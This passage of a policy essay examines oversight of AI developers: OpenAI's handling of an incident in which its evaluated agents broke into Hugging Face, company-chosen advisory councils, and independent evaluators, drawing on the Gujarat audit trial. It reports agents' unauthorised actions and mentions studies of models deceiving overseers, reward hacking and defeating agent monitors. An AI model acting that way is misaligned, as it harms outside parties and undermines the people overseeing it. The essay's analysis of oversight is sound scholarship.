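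OpenAI's record partly shows who inside the company could stop work. Its responders stopped the evaluation on 19 July, and outsiders can compare the time between the alert and the first stops with that in the next incident. But the record doesn't name the person who had the authority to stop work. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart, which presumably was not clear enough in July.

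OpenAI was also rearranging its safety staff at the time. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, an outsider would have had trouble working out whom to ask about the restart.

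Several parties outside the company could check its decisions, but none could stop the evaluation. METR and Redwood Research could study it afterwards and publish their findings, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, and the attorneys general could demand records and go to court. Shortly after California sued, OpenAI named four outside evaluators who would get access to its internal models and systems, but that access does not include the right to stop anything.

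On speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish two lengths of time for every new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed beforehand.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, but its only review team needs five months for each. After a year it has built four models and reviewed one. The second is under review, and the other two are waiting. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished work of this kind *review debt*. They see no natural limit for the ratio between development time and review time, and a review may be excellent even if it is quick, or miss the main danger even if it is slow. So they also ask each company to publish in advance what it must finish checking before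 it takes the next step.

Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later. Neither clock would have recorded this delay, because the prototype was not heading for release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies also measure the time between a warning and a proper assessment of it. If OpenAI had barred evaluations from restarting while such a warning was unexplained, they would probably have stayed off on 7 July, provided that someone had passed on the warning.

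OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert would help only if the person on call stopped the run, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is developing a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert quickly. This change is more promising because the work would stop unless a person decided to continue it.

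The case for the three questions rests mostly on analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervision, but concede that these don't prove their measures would work for AI. The four disclose that three of them also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so those three might benefit if companies followed their advice.

### Scapegoats and excessive caution

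Naming a person for each decision could make decisions worse. Suppose a break-in would cost a company 100 times as much as stopping an evaluation. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%.

Now suppose the company judges the engineer on call by results. She loses 1 point of reputation for a needless stop and 20 for a break-in on her watch. If the chance of a break-in is 2%, she should stop the evaluation. But she would lose 0.98 points on average by stopping it (0.98 × 1) and only 0.4 by letting it run (0.02 × 20), so she lets it run.

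To deter others, the company then raises her penalty for a break-in to 500. If the chance of a break-in is only 0.5%, her expected loss is 2.5 if she lets the evaluation run and about 1 if she stops it. She stops it, although the company loses 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

Their remedy is close to what Lerner and Tetlock's review would suggest. Reviewers should ask whether the engineer disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain she was and answered any objection in writing. If they judge her by whether she estimated the risk sensibly and applied the 1% rule, she has no reason to be too bold or too timid. This is difficult after a disaster because reviewers know the outcome, and a risk that looked like 0.5% at the time may look like 50% to them.

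The named person may also not be the one responsible. It would have been easy to blame the Hugging Face attack on whoever was on call on 27 June, who probably had little say over how OpenAI designed its tests or when it restarted them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the named person to be senior, and they want a record of everyone who supplied evidence or objected. The public would see who made the decision, but only an independent supervisor would see who had argued against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the principle from Toyota, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished.

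In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, giving staff reason to wonder whether they had that protection. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the attack. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

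OpenAI alone decided the case, and it has not published its specific grounds for dismissing the three. It may be right about them, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual dismissals. But an employee thinking of objecting to the next restart cannot check which account is true, and may decide it is safer to say nothing.

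## Advisory councils chosen by the company: Google, Axon and Meta

Outside advisers can object more safely than employees because they usually have another job. Google, Meta and the police-equipment maker Axon each set up a council of outsiders and picked its first members. The councils differed greatly in how they could respond when the company ignored them and in how likely they were to survive a dispute with it.

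### Nine days at Google

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, presented it as an addition to the company's internal reviews. Google asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

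Mobile World Live reported that one of the eight members, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within a week because he did not think the council was the "right forum" for such questions. Thousands of Google employees demanded the removal of another member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* quotes their description of her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". The choice of a drone-company executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

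The dispute was about who should sit on the council, not about its advice. A defender of James's appointment could argue that advisers who all pleased Google's staff would share the staff's blind spots. Google was badly placed to settle the dispute because it had chosen every member itself. Dropping James would have shown the other members that they could lose their seats by becoming unpopular, while keeping her would have meant defending the choice against thousands of employees. Those employees had no formal say over the council, but Google needed them, just as OpenAI needed its staff four years later.

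### Axon's armed drones

Axon makes Taser stun guns. In 2022 its AI ethics board had twelve members, with expertise in technology, policing and privacy. That spring they considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser, which the police would use only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to AI News.

A few weeks later, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes a plan to station Taser drones in places where mass shootings might happen and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Input notes that the proposal the board had reviewed included neither drones in schools nor live surveillance. Before the announcement, the board members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. They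 complained that Axon had not kept its promise to consult them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter at the time was another person with a gun, and that people needed something better (Fortune (2022)). He also thought the Taser drone belonged in the public debate about school safety. On 6 June, nine of the ethics board's twelve members resigned. Axon halted the plan (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)). Because the halt and the resignations came so close together, it is hard to tell how much one caused the other. Axon remained free to take up the idea again.

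Eight members had voted against the small trial and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had not opposed it, assuming the membership had not changed in between. That person presumably objected to the larger plan or to how Axon announced it. If all eight opponents resigned, the three members who stayed had all supported the trial. A mass resignation can therefore leave a company with the advisers most inclined to agree with it.

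### When it is worth resigning

Axon's board had the expertise to judge the drone and gave a clear answer. But it could not stop the company, so the strongest sanction left to its members was to resign and say why, but people who resign can no longer influence later decisions.

Suppose that a council's future advice is worth 8 to the public, and that if the members resign over a harmful product, the company drops it with probability 0.5. Members who care only about the public should resign if

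0.5 × harm > 8, so harm > 16.

A company that understands this can overrule its advisers on any product that does less harm than 16 without prompting them to resign. But if it overrules them often, they learn that their future advice is worth little. If the value of that advice falls to 2, they should resign over any harm above 4. The resignations at Axon fit this pattern. The nine members who resigned wrote that they had influenced some of Axon's decisions for a time but had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

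Council members can resign in protest only once. If the company announces a worse product a year later, those who resigned can't do so again, and the company can choose their replacements. One resignation also puts less pressure on a company than nine. Google's council continued after Acquisti left, though only for a few days.

### How Meta's board gets its members

Meta, then called Facebook, planned an Oversight Board of outsiders to review its decisions about which posts to remove. In its *Draft Charter* (2019), the company considered letting a separate committee choose the first members, but pointed out that someone would then have to choose the committee, and proposed to pick the members itself. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) reports that, after consulting the public, the company agreed that it should not choose the whole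 board alone. It chose four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to select another sixteen members, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020).

The Oversight Board now finds its own members. Under its bylaws, a committee of members interviews candidates and the full board votes on them (Oversight Board, 2025). The trustees who manage the board's money then have thirty days to appoint or reject each candidate the board approves. Meta and the public can both propose candidates. Meta also selects the trustees, so people it picked can veto any new member.

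Once appointed, members are fairly secure. They serve three-year terms for up to nine years, and those who have done their work and want to stay are reappointed automatically. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content, and Meta cannot remove anyone. One founding member, writing in Just Security, mentions having publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. Axon's advisers resigned in protest, but this member could object without leaving.

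The same writer thinks the board has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. Even after the company stops choosing members, the existing members may keep choosing people like themselves.

### Which rulings bind Meta

The board takes appeals from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta can also refer cases. In a letter published by Facebook (2019), Zuckerberg promised that the board's decisions would be binding "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees with it". That promise covers only decisions on particular posts. A panel of five members normally makes these decisions.

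| What the board issues | Does it bind Meta? | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling on a particular post | Yes, unless it could break the law | Restore or remove the post within seven days |
| A recommendation about rules or systems | No | Reply publicly within 60 days |
| An opinion on a policy question | No | Reply publicly within 60 days |

Meta's most important moderation mistakes are often in its systems. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that Meta's reviewers had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images, so software automatically removed copies of it. The board could order Meta to restore the post in the case before it, but could only recommend that Meta fix the bank. Meta did set up a team to manage such banks better.

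The board also depends on Meta for information. Meta must supply the post, its history and the reasons for the original decision, but it can refuse to supply anything else it considers unnecessary, technically impractical or legally sensitive. The board concedes that it never gets as much access as it would like. After a whistleblower revealed that Meta gave prominent users' posts extra checks before removing them, which could leave harmful posts up for days, the board investigated and made 32 recommendations. By Meta's figures, the time needed for most of these checks later fell by 96%, so the board could improve the system considerably once it knew what to ask about.

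In January 2025, Zuckerberg began winding down Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration. Three months later, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The changes probably affected far more posts than any of the board's rulings, but the board had no power to block them. Meta later asked the board for its opinion on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts, to other countries. When Meta announced tests in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026, the board's co-chairs could respond only with a public statement (Oversight Board, 2026).

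### Who counts the recommendations

By the end of 2025, Meta had replied to 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In its five-year report, the board says Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, or about 235 recommendations, but that includes some still in progress and others that Meta described as work it already did. The 75% may include them too, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the share of recommendations that changed anything.

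Meta publishes the status of each recommendation, and the board's data team makes a separate assessment and asks Meta for proof. This is better than relying on Meta's assessment alone, though much of the proof can come only from Meta.

A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose a council makes three cheap recommendations that would each prevent 1 unit of harm and an expensive one that would prevent 20. If the company adopts only the three cheap ones, it can report a 75% adoption rate after preventing 13% of the harm (3 of 23 units).

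Some of the board's recommendations have had effects that matter outside Meta. After the board persuaded Meta that a common Iranian protest slogan was political speech and not a death threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the accounts the board reports on. This increase is more informative than the adoption rate because it measures what happened to users.

### A trust that needs refilling

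Meta funds the board through a trust. According to Lawfare, Meta initially put in $130 million, which was meant to last six years. In 2024, it promised at least $30 million a year for another three years. Meta cannot take back money it has already given, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by emptying the trust.

Meta can decide not to renew the Oversight Board's funding. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding sharply and might end it after 2028. The next month, the board announced that Meta would add $13 million to keep it running through 2028, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

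Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure at the time, so the cuts may have been unrelated to the board's criticism. Even so, Meta will decide whether the board still exists in 2029, and a member who is thinking of criticising the company in 2027 knows that.

The board would depend less on Meta, its only customer, if other companies also paid for its services. Its members have argued that their experience would be useful to developers of generative AI, but Quartz (2026) explains that working with those companies would require changes to the board's legal documents. Meta can make this harder because it must agree to any change to the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023). According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, the board has taken formal steps towards working with other companies, but Meta has so far declined to go ahead.

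### Two design choices, tested

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out five choices that a company has to make:

- what the board is responsible for
- what legal structure it has
- who sits on it
- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company
- what resources it needs

The three councils allow a rough test of the second and fourth choices.

A separate legal structure should make a council harder to abolish. Google ended its council after nine days and announced the decision in a note above Walker's original post. Meta's board has lasted since 2020, and its members have contracts with a company that the trust owns, not with Meta. Meta may also have wanted its council more than Google did, which could partly explain why the board has lasted. The trust cannot force Meta to keep paying, but it makes closing the board take years, during which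 the members can go on issuing rulings.

The evidence on whether decisions need to be binding is more mixed. Axon's plan for schools suggests that a company will ignore advice it doesn't have to follow. But the same board had influenced Axon before, and Meta has acted on many recommendations that it could have refused. Non-binding advice probably works as long as following it harms the company less than refusing it in public. Meta's duty to reply within 60 days helps because it makes a refusal visible.

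Companies also decide which powers to give their councils. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while shelving an AI model could cost a developer billions. Meta's compliance with its board's rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey an outside council that rejected a release.

### Why let the company choose?

A company often knows best what expertise it lacks. A drone maker with plenty of engineers may realise that nobody on its staff understands how schools work, while an outside selection panel might choose another engineer. Executives are also more likely to listen to advisers they trust and, as with friendly boards, may tell them more. Facebook's point about the selection committee is a good one too, because under any alternative somebody else would still have to make the first choice.

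Advisers chosen by a company sometimes oppose it, despite the usual objection that companies will choose people who agree with them. Axon's board voted two to one against the company's proposal, and Meta's board rebuked Meta in public. But a company risks little by appointing critics it can ignore, so the loyalty-competence trade-off gives it little reason to avoid them. If Axon's board had been able to veto products, Smith might have been more careful about whom he appointed.

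This suggests that a company should give up more control over appointments as it gives a council more power. Meta has done this in part. The founding member who wrote in Just Security would go further, with open worldwide nominations and money from an industry-wide fund. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that AI companies have a council that mixes experts with members of the public and rotates its membership. The council might also hold a seat on the company's board of directors. Rotation would make it harder for a company to win over the members, though new ones would need time to learn how the models work.

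### From posts to AI models

Meta's Oversight Board already does some work on AI. It persuaded Meta to label AI-generated images and videos, and in late 2025 it decided its first case about a celebrity endorsement faked with AI. But most of its work concerns what people post. An AI developer could copy the board's secure terms of office, and the system of published reasons and public replies, with little change.

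Rulings on individual items would be less useful for chatbots than for posts, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A post stays the same while a panel studies it, and Meta can search for identical copies afterwards. A council overseeing a chatbot would need to order changes to the model or to how the developer tests it, but Meta's board can only make recommendations about systems of that kind.

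The timetable is also too slow. The board allows up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Meta then has seven days to act, which brings the total to 187 days. In urgent cases the board can finish within 30 days. If OpenAI had referred the security alert of 27 June 2026 to a council with a 30-day deadline, the council could have taken until 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

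## Outside evaluators: who picks and pays them

Advisory councils mostly judge what a company shows them. Outside evaluators can run their own tests, but the developer usually decides which evaluators to let in and sometimes pays them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution audits of factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The High Court of the state of Gujarat introduced outside pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution board. On paper, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

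But a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although properly taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), four economists tested a new system on all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

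- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

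Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The old system's auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for dust and soot, but the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

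Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. The new system therefore made existing auditors more honest by changing their incentives, and didn't depend on finding more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

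Honest audits posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest reports might have had much less effect if the board had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

### Why the four parts may need each other

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful. But every auditor in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent repeat check there.

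A simple example shows why one part might do little without the others. Suppose that a false report keeps a client whose future fees are worth 20 to the auditor, and that an auditor caught lying loses a certificate worth 60. If there is a 20% chance of a repeat check that exposes the lie, he expects to lose

0.2 × 60 = 12,

so lying still pays. If somebody else assigns the auditors, a lenient report no longer wins him any future fees, and the same 20% chance is enough to keep him honest. The plant could still bribe him, but it would have to offer more than 12.

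The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure soot, so the trial was mainly about the harm from conflicts of interest. It provides less evidence about the harm from evaluators' lack of skill, which may be larger in AI, where an honest evaluator can fail to notice that a model is hiding something. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat. An engineering college can repeat a soot reading with the same equipment, but two AI evaluators may disagree about which test to run. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

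### OpenAI's four assessors

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models, data or staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let such evaluators in. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, after security incidents that summer, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

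Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who control them, has the clearest terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

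The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to learn how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

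Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company may still hesitate to criticise a possible buyer.

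OpenAI chose all four organisations. In many cases it also approves the individual assessors and decides which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It is less clear who pays the other three. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI generally compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing power, whether or not the results are favourable.

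Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions. Transluce has a reputation to protect, so it may well be frank, but it will write its first report while hoping to be invited back. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them.

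### What the assessors may see and publish

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports before publication, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for removals because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers will then know that some evidence is missing, though they cannot judge whether it supported those conclusions.

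The limits on talking to staff may matter more. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

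Suppose that 3 of 100 engineers know that a manager ignored a warning. If Apollo interviewed 20 engineers at random, the chance of including at least one of the three would be

1 − (80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) = 49%.

If OpenAI chose the 20, it could leave out all three, perhaps without knowing what they had seen. One of them could still approach Apollo, but OpenAI would find out, and an employee might not want to take that risk after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

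### Was Altman's promise kept?

The November terms let assessors see much less than an employee usually can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

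Two of the dismissed researchers have criticised the terms. Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that during his last week at the company he heard outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised much more. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms support their main point.

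OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of industry standards does not explain why OpenAI chose a lower standard than the one Altman had already promised, though it is reasonable to begin with a pilot when nobody has much experience of such work.

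On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot work. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Limited access can still produce useful results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same kind of testing at Anthropic in the spring. So evaluators a company chooses do sometimes publish bad news about it. But a company has good reason to welcome a list of faults it can repair, and may be less welcoming to an evaluator who concludes that it should not release a finished model.

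OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding about how managers handled a warning, where it mainly protects the managers.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before OpenAI's agreements, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. A six-week visit cannot provide continuous assessment, because Transluce will not be there if OpenAI begins a risky training run in the seventh week.

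### How far Anthropic has gone

Anthropic gave METR much broader access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models.

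Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on removing information in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators published, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

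METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has the lowest. Evaluators at that level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. A mistake in that part could be especially dangerous, but so could publishing too much detail, so Anthropic has a better reason than usual to check the text.

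Anthropic also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Under Anthropic's own requirements, evaluators must not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people running the partnership may still want it to continue.

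METR will fund its own work at Anthropic. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

More than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", with no other significant business with AI developers and no payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee would meet the condition on payment, but Gujarat's old audit system suggests that it isn't enough. An auditor who earns the same fee for every report can still hope that a lenient one will bring him more work.

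| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks the findings | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The pollution board |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The pollution board |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR pays its own way; unclear for the others | No regular recheck known | OpenAI |
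| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | No regular recheck known | Anthropic |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No regular recheck known | Anthropic |

The last column shows the biggest difference between Gujarat and the AI companies. Gujarat's auditors could not close a plant, but they reported to a board that could. METR reports to the public and to the company it is assessing. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

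### The White House accord

ITPro quotes OpenAI as linking its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

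OpenAI evidently believes that assessors it has picked can help it meet this commitment. If it is right, the accord lets the company choose its assessor, as Gujarat's old system did. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger promise. The difference matters because a company can be independently assessed without giving anyone an employee's access.

### Paying evaluators from a common pool

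Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators.

Gujarat combined its central pool with random assignment, and an AI fund would probably need to do something similar. If each developer still chose its own evaluator, the evaluator would have the same reason to please the developer, even though the money came from the fund.

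Developers must also be unable to stop paying when they dislike a report. Suppose five developers each contribute 20 a year to a fund that spends 100 on evaluations. If one can leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers risk losing a fifth of their budget whenever they assign a strict evaluator. A legal duty to contribute would solve this. Payment several years in advance would help for a while, but the fund would eventually need more money, as Meta's Oversight Board did.

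#### Too few experts

Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because dozens of firms could take the same standard measurements. Far fewer organisations can investigate an advanced AI model, and one of them, METR, is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose that four evaluators are available. One would find a certain hidden danger 80% of the time, and each of the others 40% of the time. A lottery would find it

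(80% + 3 × 40%) ÷ 4 = 50%

of the time. A developer that honestly wanted to know could choose the best evaluator and find it 80% of the time, while one that wanted a lenient report would choose one of the others. The lottery therefore does better only if developers choose leniently more than three-quarters of the time. An independent body that knew the evaluators well could beat both by sending the best one.

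A shortage of people also limits what any evaluator can do. After the attack on Hugging Face, the three outside investigators had only six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More money could pay for training new evaluators but would not quickly produce many experienced ones.

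If every developer relies on METR, a METR method that misses a danger at Anthropic will probably miss it at OpenAI too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

#### Secrets

An evaluator who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. Anthropic gives this as its reason for restricting access to the design of its models. METR's team at Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This reduces the risk but also prevents the team from asking those colleagues for help.

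Outside evaluators can also be targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

These are good reasons to screen evaluators, but they do not require the developer to have the final say. A developer that objected to a particular person could be required to convince the assigning body that the risk was real. It could also be allowed one or two unexplained objections a year. Too many would let it keep rejecting evaluators until it got a lenient one.

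#### Who chooses the assigner?

A body that assigns evaluators would have the power to hand out work, and developers would try to influence it. They could offer its staff well-paid jobs or press for rules that admitted only friendly evaluators. If a government ran the body, officials might send the strictest evaluators to companies they disliked. A captured body could also weaken every assessment at once, whereas a developer that picks a weak evaluator under the present system affects only its own.

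A lottery would reduce this danger, because the body could not promise any developer a particular evaluator. The body would still decide who was on the list, but it could no longer match each evaluator to the problem they understand best. As a compromise, it could draw at random from the few evaluators qualified for each kind of test and have a second team repeat some of the work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the repeat checks were not allowed to audit those plants themselves, so they had no future business there to protect.

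## Panels appointed by many governments: the United Nations and the European Union

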